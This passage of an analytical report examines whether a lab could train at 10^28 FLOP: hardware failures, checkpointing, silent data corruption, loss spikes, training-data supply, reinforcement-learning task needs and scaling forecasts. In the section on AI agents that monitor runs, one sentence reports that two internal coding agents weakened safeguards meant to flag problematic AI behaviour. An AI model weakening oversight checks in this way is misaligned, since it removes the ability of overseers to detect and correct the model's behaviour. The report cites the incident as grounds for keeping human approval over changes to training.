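That figure could easily be too high. Software bugs and unplanned maintenance caused a fifth of Llama 3's interruptions, and these may not increase in proportion to the number of chips, although larger runs can expose new bugs, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5. Labs also get better at preventing failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's earlier OPT-175B run had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs. That is about six times Llama 3's rate per GPU. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3 if each server held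 eight GPUs. At the lower rate, the example run would have about 330 failures a day.

The figure could also be too low. New hardware usually fails more often at first because of manufacturing and installation faults. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* treats the Llama 3 chips as already past that stage, but many of the example lab's chips would be newer. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which implies about 930 a day for the example run. They describe this as production data, but the rate of one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours is the same as in a 2025 Meta projection quoted in Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026). Their figure may therefore not be fully independent of that projection.

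The number of failures matters less than how long each one stops the run. At 550 failures a day, the run would lose 5% of its time if each stopped it for 8 seconds, and would barely progress if each stopped it for several minutes.

### Saving progress

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters and everything else the lab needs to resume training. After a failure, the software loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving more often reduces the amount of work to repeat but takes up more time.

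Let c be the time needed to save, M the average time between failures, and t the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction c/t of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it costs t/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The fraction of time lost is therefore

c/t + t/2M

and it is smallest when

t = √(2cM)

Epoch AI estimated that saving a checkpoint took about 2.5 seconds for Llama 3. With three hours between failures, the best interval between checkpoints was about four minutes, and saving checkpoints and repeating lost work together took up about 2% of the time.

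The example run's model has 9 trillion parameters, 22 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At 12 bytes per parameter, including the optimizer's records, its checkpoint would take about 110 terabytes. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes a second, so saving it would take 55 seconds. The square-root rule works only when saving takes much less time than the gap between failures, which would be 2.6 minutes here. Epoch AI's exact formula, which also works when saving takes longer, gives a best checkpoint interval of about 105 seconds and a run that takes nearly twice as long, even if restarts were instant.

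Keeping the copies in the memory of other chips would work better than buying faster storage. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google did this for its first Gemini models, and that the productive share of its largest job rose from 85% to 97%. If the example lab spreads four copies across all its GPUs, and each GPU can send 50 gigabytes a second, as Epoch AI assumes, each save would take about 8 milliseconds. The lab could then save after every 2.9-second step and lose only about 1% of its time to saving and repeated work. It would still need an occasional checkpoint in ordinary storage, because a power cut could erase all four copies.

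Epoch AI concludes from calculations like these that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. It estimates that even for a model no larger than Llama 3.1 405B, saving to memory would work on up to about 560 million GPUs. At that limit, saving takes as long as the gap between failures. But the estimate leaves out the time needed to restart, which is currently a larger problem than the time needed to save.

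### Recovering while the run continues

A full restart took up to 10 minutes on Meta's cluster of 98,000 GPUs, even after a lot of work to shorten it. Reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. The first step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each stops training for 10, only 44% of the time is left for training. The example run would do far worse, because if failures come at random, only about one 10-minute restart in 45 would finish before the next failure.

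Spare machines remove part of the delay. Meta's scheduler could take up to five minutes to find a replacement GPU, so Meta kept some ready. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run that had hardware problems almost every week and kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. A large run needs proportionally fewer spares. If each of the example run's 550 daily failures put an eight-GPU server out of use for a day, the lab would need about 4,400 spare GPUs, or 0.4% of the total. If it had to withdraw all 72 GPUs in a Grace Blackwell group each time, it would need about 40,000, or 3.4%.

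To avoid full restarts, Salpekar and colleagues divided the 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 soon continue training. Once repaired, the group copies the current state from a healthy one. In its first step back, it contributes a gradient of zero instead of computing one, and receives the same update as the other groups.

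They estimate that this raises the productive share from 44% to 80%. In every 18 minutes, all 12 groups would work for eight minutes, 11 would work for seven, and everything would stop for three. The estimate looks slightly high. When they deliberately stopped one group, training halted for about three minutes, then for another 100 seconds when the group returned, which would give a productive share of about 72%. They traced 90 seconds of the first halt to a bug and a power-control feature and worked out fixes for both, but had not yet repeated the test.

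The power-control feature was there because a run's power draw changes abruptly when all its chips stop or start together. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts when training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. The example run would draw about 3 gigawatts, and neither the lab nor its electricity suppliers would want a large part of that load to drop and recover hundreds of times a day.

Google used a similar method to train Gemini 2.5 across several data centres. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training continued at about 97% of full speed while the failed part recovered. About half of the time still lost came from rare cases in which the method failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that 93% of training time was productive, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0 at a smaller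 scale. ByteDance also reached 97% in a three-month job, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

| Run or test | Chips | Productive share of time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance job | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 GPUs | 95 to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | 93% |
| Meta, full restarts | 98,000 GPUs | 44% (calculated) |
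| Meta, recovery by group | 98,000 GPUs | 72 to 80% (calculated) |

The example run would need much shorter halts than any of these, because even 20 seconds per failure would take up 13% of its time. Missing groups would be a smaller problem. With Meta's group size, the run would have about 142 groups. If each failed group took 10 minutes to return, about four would be missing at any moment, less than 3% of the total.

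Meta waited 60 seconds, or three steps, before treating a GPU that had stopped responding as failed. Three of the example run's steps take about 9 seconds, so the lab could react much sooner. With fast reconfiguration as well, the run might be productive 85% of the time, though nobody has demonstrated this with a million chips. The hundred-day estimate uses Meta's utilization figures, which cover only the time when the chips were training. At 85%, the run would take 118 days, and the extra 18 would come out of the 80 days the lab had left for everything else.

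When groups drop out, some steps use less data than others, which could harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs by repeatedly removing up to three groups at once while training small sparse models on 500 billion tokens. The loss fluctuated more during training, but they saw no clear difference by the end.

### Silent errors

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that triggers no error message. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it, a rate that would mean about eight a day in the example run. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that factory tests miss some of the weak chips responsible, and that the heavy load of training can bring out their defects.

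One wrong number may disappear when gradients are averaged, or it may spread to every copy of the model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes experiments on real faulty machines. The training loss could look normal despite the errors, but in the worst cases it jumped and the errors ruined the model. Those cases occurred in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), not in pretraining, though the pretraining tests were short.

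Tracing numerical errors can take longer than repairing any ordinary fault. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions from numerical faults came from just seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Meta's engineers now run the same training steps several times on a suspect server and compare the results, which should be identical if the hardware is sound.

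A lab can also look for suspicious updates as they happen. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately introduced faults into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Their software checked for unusual updates and repeated the latest step when it found one, which limited the damage. In the example run, a false alarm would delay training by only about three seconds, while an error that went unnoticed for a day could ruin the whole day's work, so the lab could use a very sensitive detector. With eight errors a day, the lab would also have to remove suspect machines before investigating them.

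### Loss spikes

Loss normally falls fairly smoothly, but sometimes it jumps within a few steps. These loss spikes can come from faulty chips, unusual batches of data, or numbers inside the model that have grown too large.

Many loss spikes are harmless. In the training of *BioMatrix* (2026), a biology model, the loss recovered from several without intervention. The researchers compared saved copies of the model from before and after each prominent spike and found no lasting damage. When the loss does not recover, researchers usually go back to a checkpoint from before the spike, skip the data that preceded it, and continue. Little computing time is lost if this works the first time.

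Luck and design can make one large run much less stable than another, even at the same lab. DeepSeek reported that V3, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, had no irrecoverable loss spikes and needed no rollbacks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rolling back V3's successor to a checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily.

DeepSeek found two remedies that worked. V4 is a sparse model, so it has a routing network that chooses which experts process each token. The network and the rest of the model normally update together at every step. When the software detects a spike, it goes back to a slightly earlier point in training, trains with the two updates decoupled for a while, then returns to the normal method. DeepSeek says this added almost no training time overall, because the software did it only when a spike occurred. The second remedy was to limit certain values inside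 each layer to between −10 and 10.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, a sparse model with a trillion parameters, had no loss spikes during its 15.5 trillion tokens of training in 2025. Moonshot used the Muon optimizer with an addition that limits attention scores, which relate tokens to one another, by shrinking the parameters that produce them whenever the scores grow too large. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, had few loss spikes, and none needed intervention. Meta had started with smaller batches to keep training stable, and had found and fixed several numerical faults by comparing the loss across different ways of dividing the work among chips.

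Researchers are still finding simpler remedies for loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) compares several in models of up to about 1.4 billion parameters. One of the most effective was replacing AdamW with an older, simpler optimizer in the output layer only. In a single test at the largest size, this also gave a lower final loss than keeping AdamW and using either of two other remedies.

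A lab can reasonably expect to stabilize a large run, but it has little assurance of doing so on schedule. DeepSeek had trouble training V4 even though an earlier run had gone smoothly. The example lab would be increasing its compute tenfold, and an instability that took two weeks to understand would use up most of the slack left in its schedule.

### AI agents that monitor runs

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its AI agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The estimates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

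Ordinary software already deals with most hardware failures, so agents would help mainly with those that now need an engineer. Llama 3's training run had three such failures in 54 days. At the same rate per GPU, the example run would have about four a day. If agents could handle 79% of them, engineers would be left with about one a day. Agents could also start work immediately at any hour. With a million chips idle, that faster response could matter more than the saving in salaries.

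But finding a problem is easier than fixing it, and the 79% may include many routine checks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. A silent error that an agent misses could spoil days of training, whereas an unnecessary restart might waste only minutes. OpenAI also reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A lab might reasonably let agents investigate faults and remove servers, but ask an engineer to approve any change to the training method.

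### Evidence from larger runs

GPT-6 Astra is the most useful comparison because OpenAI completed its training on just over 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. If OpenAI published the number of failures, the time lost to each, and the work it had to repeat after loss spikes, outsiders could extrapolate to the example run by a factor of 12. Without those figures, they have to extrapolate by a factor of 71 from Llama 3, which was trained on an older kind of chip.

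The example lab should already have these figures from its own 10^27 run. As Meta did, it could also test recovery by disconnecting a group of GPUs on purpose. The lab could try this first on one campus and then on all of them together. If training resumed within about 10 seconds each time, hardware failures would probably not ruin the schedule. If it took a minute, the lab would need better software before starting the larger run.

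Some of this testing can begin before the chips arrive. Meta built a tool that emulates a large cluster on ordinary processors. In an emulation of 100,000 GPUs, the system took 9 seconds to agree on which groups were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later took the same time. Loss spikes are harder to test for in advance, because the emulator skips the model's calculations and some instabilities may appear only after weeks of training at full size.

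## Whether there is enough to train on

Even with a million chips running reliably, the example lab needs enough training data. At the Chinchilla ratio, the run needs 180 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. RL also needs tasks whose answers a program can check, and labs can run short of those too.

### Why more compute calls for more text

The Chinchilla ratio comes from a formula that DeepMind's researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

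loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, each seen once. The other letters are constants. E is the loss that no model can remove, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a model too small to represent the patterns in the text, and the third is the loss added by having too little text to learn them from. If a lab enlarges only the model, the third term doesn't shrink.

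A lab with too little text can still train a larger model on what it has. If the example lab could find only the 58 trillion tokens that its 10^27 FLOP run needed at the Chinchilla ratio, it could still use 10^28 FLOP in a single pass by training a model with 29 trillion parameters instead of the 9 trillion that the ratio calls for. The larger model would be much more expensive to serve.

Most developers instead use more text per parameter. The example run would need 320 trillion tokens at 60 tokens per active parameter, and a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) at 600. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses the higher ratio in one of its forecasts, following DeepSeek V4.

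### The stock of public text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, so the central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. After they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their median for the index was 510 trillion.

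Much of this is spam, boilerplate or duplicates. They judged that a lab could use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text, or 51 to 204 trillion tokens, without significantly harming the model. They then raised the total severalfold because a lab can train a model on the same text more than once. The 300 trillion already includes this repetition, so a lab can't raise that figure by repeating the text again.

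The example lab's supply of text depends mainly on how strictly it filters. The table shows the effect of applying different filters to the web. The second and fourth rows use a collection of 240 trillion tokens gathered before 2023 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages.

| Source of text | Unique tokens | Passes needed for 180 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered public dataset | 3.8 trillion | 47 |
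| Common Crawl collection with the looser RefinedWeb filter | About 31 trillion | 6 |
| Usable share of the indexed web | 51 to 204 trillion | 1 to 3.5 |
| Common Crawl collection without filtering | 240 trillion | Less than 1 |

More text exists outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. But training on private messages would seriously violate their writers' privacy, and competing companies own different parts of this text. Labs could also pay people to write more, but ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

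### How the forecast looks in 2026

Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that language models would use up the effective stock of text between 2026 and 2032. Their median was 2028, when they expected a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If labs used five times the Chinchilla ratio, the stock would run out about a year earlier, with a run of only 6 × 10^27 FLOP. In a 2022 version of the forecast, they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could match books and papers, and that repeating text did less harm than expected.

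The 2028 date now looks early for models trained at the Chinchilla ratio. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would use 53 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's. The largest run would reach that size in mid-2029 at the long-run growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, but not until the mid-2030s at the slower pace since early 2025. The date depends just as much on how many tokens labs use per parameter, which the largest labs rarely disclose. Smaller open models are still far from the limit. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nvidia's public collection. Other common tokenizers would count the same text as more than 15 trillion tokens, so comparisons between datasets are only approximate.

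The example lab would use about 60% of the central estimate of available training data at the Chinchilla ratio, and slightly more than all of it at 60 tokens per active parameter. It would therefore reach the limit earlier than the industry as a whole.

### Repeating text

The easiest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes did almost no harm compared with using fresh text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they still saw meaningful gains up to about 16 passes, and none beyond 40. In their formula, U unique tokens with R extra passes are worth

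U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

fresh tokens. The constant R\* is the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the original text. Under this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they do become harmful. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. With enough passes, the models began to overfit, which means they memorized details of the training text that did not help with new text. Larger models overfitted sooner. The simplest version of their law treats repeated tokens as fresh but adds a penalty to the loss, with P a fitted constant:

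P × R × N/U

They tested their approach with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Treating repeats as fresh text led to a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes, which reached a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff's law led to 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave 19.3. A fuller version of the new law led to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave the best result, 17.7.

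The penalty should be small for the example run. If the lab made two passes over 90 trillion unique tokens, N/U would be 0.1, compared with 4.4 for the model that won the test.

But a second pass may add almost nothing, even if it does no harm. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that R\* falls as models grow and as they get more text per parameter. Extrapolating, they recommend four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer for larger ones. For a model of 9 trillion parameters and 90 trillion unique tokens, their fitted formula gives an R\* of about 0.1, so the text would be worth less than 100 trillion fresh tokens however many times the lab repeated it.

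That applies the formula to a model 15,000 times larger than any they trained, so the exact figure is unreliable. In a shorter extrapolation, a law they fitted only to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger fairly well. If the trend continues even roughly, the estimate of 300 trillion tokens is too high for the largest models, because it multiplies the stock to account for repeated data. The lab would have only the 51 to 204 trillion unique tokens, and the example run could need most of them.

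### Filtering less

A lab can also filter out less text. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it helped. Small models did better with filtering, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

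Even very poor text could help. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model performed better in most cases than it did without them. A shuffled document still shows which words tend to occur together. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to handle bad text separately, whereas in a small model bad text interferes with what it learns from good text.

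They repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew steadily with the size of the sample. For the full 240 trillion tokens, they predict that unfiltered text would overtake text passed through the RefinedWeb filter at about 10^30 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the example run. The lab should therefore still filter its text, though probably less strictly than developers of small models do.

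*Introspective X Training* (2026) gives similar evidence from models trained with a quality label on each piece of text. Training on only the best tier gave worse results beyond about 10^21 FLOP, while adding lower tiers helped at every budget tested. The threshold would be higher for a lab with more top-quality text.

### Spending compute to save data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how to get the best model from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens. With ordinary methods, the loss got no lower than about 3.75, because both larger models and more passes over the text eventually led to overfitting.

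They first increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so makes memorizing harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%, though it made models worse when they saw each token only once.

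Next, they trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 if the number and size of the models grew without limit, and that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best combination they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. A lab could avoid serving all the models by training a single smaller one on text that the group generates. In their test, a model of 300 million parameters trained this way kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-model group.

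If each of the five models made about 16 passes, these savings took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as a Chinchilla-style run on the same 200 million tokens. The example lab has 90 trillion unique tokens, and its 10^28 FLOP would be only about four times what a Chinchilla-style run on them would use. It could adopt stronger weight decay and perhaps train two or three models instead of one. Training separate models would suit a lab with several campuses, because the models don't need to exchange gradients. But Kim and colleagues tested their methods on at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of what the example run needs.

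### Text written by models

Models can produce new text by rewriting existing documents or by writing from scratch. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document up to 16 times, in formats such as questions and tables. At the Chinchilla ratio, training on the rewrites helped more than repeating the originals for models below about 50 million parameters, and less for those above about 190 million. Extrapolating from these results, they expect rewriting to become ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

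Earlier studies that they cite were more positive. In one, a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made training five to ten times faster. Both results could be right, since a model might learn faster from rewritten text but eventually stop learning anything new from it. The rewriting model also matters, because a small one can add little knowledge of its own. The example lab could use its 10^27 model, but public experiments do not show how much that would help a model of the next size up.

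Another concern is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. Mixing in human text seems to prevent this, at least over one generation. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text together with text written by another model of the same size. The new model was clearly better than the one that wrote the added text.

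Synthetic text is most promising where software can check it, as in mathematics and programming. A lab can generate many solutions and keep only the correct ones. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that this approach might also work in other fields, because judging work is often easier than producing it. If the judge makes mistakes, though, the benefit of generating more solutions eventually levels off.

The compute needed to generate training text depends on how much reasoning goes into each token. Suppose the generating model was trained with a tenth of the new model's compute, and reasons step by step, using ten times the usual compute per token. If both models follow the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, the generating model has √10 times fewer parameters. Generating a token therefore takes about 2 × 10/√10, or 6.3 FLOP per parameter of the new model, while training on it takes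 6. Epoch AI concluded that generating a whole dataset this way would roughly double the compute for a training run.

The example lab could not fit that into its schedule. But having its 10^27 model write 90 trillion tokens without the extra reasoning would take only about 5% of the compute for the main run. Generating text usually uses chips inefficiently. At 10% utilization, a million-chip cluster would need about three weeks. A smaller model could do the rewriting much faster.

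### Images, audio and video

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Existing methods can compress an image into the equivalent of about 22 text tokens. If each image and each second of video yielded that many, together they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. Tripling the amount of data would support a training run about ten times larger.

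This assumes that a model learns as much from a visual token as from a text token, and there is little evidence that it does. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study that found some benefit from training on text and another type of data in equal amounts. Epoch AI noted that training sets for models that handle images were typically 10 to 40% images. With a larger share than that, a lab might improve its model's vision without making it much better at reasoning or writing code.

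Transcribing speech gives ordinary text, but too little of it. Epoch AI estimated that up to a trillion seconds of audio was publicly available. At about three tokens a second, transcribing all of it would yield at most 3 trillion tokens, less than 2% of what the example run needs.

### How much better data has helped

Better text can substitute for more text, and Patel and Han tried to measure how much better text has contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, with recipes ranging from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The most recent data came from crawls of the whole web, selected by a filter trained to recognize text that improves models.

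Researchers trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each. They compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different text. They repeated the training with different random starting points to reduce noise.

At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a lab could benefit from the latest data without the latest recipe.

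These results are good evidence that cleaning and selecting text matters for small models, but weaker evidence about the example run, which uses a billion times as much compute. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText had enough text for that, whereas the example run would have to repeat it 20,000 times. The experiment therefore mostly compared the quality of the datasets and hardly tested the value of having more text.

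The results from Mohri and colleagues support Patel and Han's own expectation that filtering matters less for large models. A small experiment also can't measure how much improvements in model design help to make large runs possible. The choice of benchmarks may favour data as well. Mohri and colleagues cite a study in which filtering with a quality classifier improved a model's benchmark scores but not its prediction of high-quality text.

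Together, the two gains amount to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimated factor of 2.5 per year for progress in language models generally. Some of the difference may come from improvements that only help at larger scales. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the example lab would gain more from better data or from better model design.

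### Tasks for reinforcement learning

In RL, a lab can give a model the same task many times, but the task stops being useful once the model has learned it. In a common method, the model makes perhaps 16 attempts at each task. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. Labs therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and fewer of the old tasks qualify as the model improves.

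*HybridResearcher* (2026) found that an AI agent learned to do research better from a selected set of tasks than from a much larger pool of 21,000 candidates. Only 38% of the groups of attempts at tasks from the full pool gave a useful signal, compared with 71% for the selected set. With the same training method, the agent scored 27.2% after training on the selected set and 21.0% after training on the full pool.

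Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the benefit of RL changes with compute. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems to test it. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

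R₀ is the initial success rate, A the ceiling, and Cmid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's best method, B was about 2. The model therefore makes 90% of its possible gain by three times Cmid and 99% by ten times, after which more compute has almost no effect.

The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings, so a lab that chose by early results could pick the wrong one. Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model all raised the ceiling. The larger model passed the small one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

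In these experiments, more compute meant more passes over the same problems. ScaleRL stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. The curve therefore describes training on a fixed set of problems, and adding new ones might raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues list the effect of the amount of RL data as future work.

### How many tasks the example run might need

If the example lab spent half its compute on RL, it would use about 14,000 times as many GPU-hours as the largest ScaleRL run. But its model would have about 6.5 trillion parameters, 800 times as many as the model in that run, so each attempt of the same length would take 800 times as much compute. The lab would therefore make about 17 times as many attempts. If it reused tasks to the same extent, it would need about 17 times as many tasks, or roughly 900,000. Longer attempts would reduce that number,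 and a sparse model would increase it.

At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, the chips for half the run would cost about $5 billion to $10 billion, or $6,000 to $12,000 per task. A lab could pay $1,000 for each task and still spend far more on chips. There is little public evidence on what suitable tasks cost, and a realistic software project or scientific problem could cost much more than a mathematics question, but a lab operating at this scale can afford to pay experts well.

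Time may be a bigger problem than money. RL comes after pretraining, so people could write tasks during both the 80 days of preparation and the roughly 50 days of pretraining. If each person finished one task per working day, the lab would need about 10,000 people. Models could do much of the work, but someone would still have to verify that the checking programs accept only correct answers.

The lab also can't measure how difficult the tasks are for its new model until pretraining ends. It can test them on the 10^27 model and favour those it rarely solves, but many may be too easy for the new one. Ordering far more than 900,000 tasks would be a sensible precaution.

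Long tasks are especially hard to supply because each takes more work to write, and they also slow down RL. But labs may now need fewer of them. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when they get more compute per task than they ever used in training. If so, a lab could train mostly on shorter tasks and let the deployed model work for longer. Tillman thinks labs began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. It probably works best where a model can recognize partial progress, as in mathematics.

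### What the lab can fix in six months

Collecting more web text would make little difference. Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by at most 10% a year, so it would grow by no more than 5% in six months. Licensing deals with publishers can bring in good books and journalism, but far fewer than a hundred trillion tokens.

If the lab kept the raw pages from its earlier crawls, it could filter them again less strictly within weeks, while its 10^27 model rewrote some of the best documents. This would probably provide enough text for a dense model at the Chinchilla ratio. A run at 60 tokens per active parameter would depend heavily on repeated or synthetic text, whose value for such a large model is uncertain. The lab could avoid some of that risk by training a larger model on fewer tokens, but that model would cost more to serve.

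It is probably too late to rely on video unless the lab has already tested how much video helps with other skills. RL tasks are easier to add late, because the lab needs them only after pretraining.

The most important thing to test is how well repeated text works, and the lab could do that in about a week on 10,000 of its GPUs. It would train three models of 70 billion parameters, one on four passes over 1.4 trillion tokens and the other two on a single pass over 5.6 trillion and 2.2 trillion fresh tokens. If Muennighoff's results hold for large models, the model trained on repeated text should do nearly as well as the one trained on 5.6 trillion fresh tokens. The formula from Qin and colleagues predicts that it will only match the one trained on 2.2 trillion. Together, the three runs would take less than 1% of the compute the lab used for its 10^27 model. A fourth run, with rewritten text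 in place of the three extra passes, would show whether rewriting text works better than repeating it.

Labs could help outsiders judge the shortage by publishing how many unique tokens they used, how many passes they made over them, and how much of the text models generated. For RL, the most useful figures would be the number of tasks and the share that still gave a learning signal when training stopped.

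## Whether a lab can skip steps in scale

Even with enough chips, power and text for the example run, the lab would partly be guessing how it will turn out, because nobody there has trained a model that large. Small runs, which take days instead of months, can reduce the guesswork. How far the lab can safely jump in scale depends on what the small runs don't show.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

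A lab usually trains a series of models, each with several times the compute of the one before, and keeps the design, the mix of data and the training method the same. It then fits a curve to their final losses. The simplest version is

loss = c + a × C^(−b)

where C is compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curve gives a forecast for the large run. The series itself is cheap. Runs of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP add up to about 1% of the example run, and the 116,000 GPUs that the lab used for its 10^27 run could do all three in 11 days.

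OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known success. Its March 2023 technical report describes fitting a curve like this to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any results from it, and GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code matched the forecast almost exactly. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. That forecast was mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

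The example lab's factor of ten is far smaller than a factor of 10,000. But OpenAI chose which forecast to publish, and outsiders can't tell from one accurate forecast how many others were wrong.

The Chinchilla formula shows how far off a forecast can be. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from the charts in its paper, found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, and calculated new ones. With DeepMind's constants, going from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio lowers the loss by 0.024, to 1.75. With Epoch AI's, it lowers the loss by 0.014, to 1.84. The gap between the two final losses is several times larger than either improvement. The example lab's forecast should be much more accurate, because the lab has its own results up to 10^27 FLOP and has to extend the curve by only one step.

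A forecast from small runs holds only if the large run uses the same training recipe. If the small runs used each document once, and the large run has to repeat text or filter it less strictly, the forecast doesn't apply. The lab can simulate the data shortage by repeating text in its small runs too, but the value of repeated text seems to depend on the size of the model, so those runs may still predict the large run poorly.

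### Carrying settings over from small models

The lab also has to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high makes training unstable. The best value normally changes with the size of the model, and a lab can't test several values with training runs of 10^28 FLOP.

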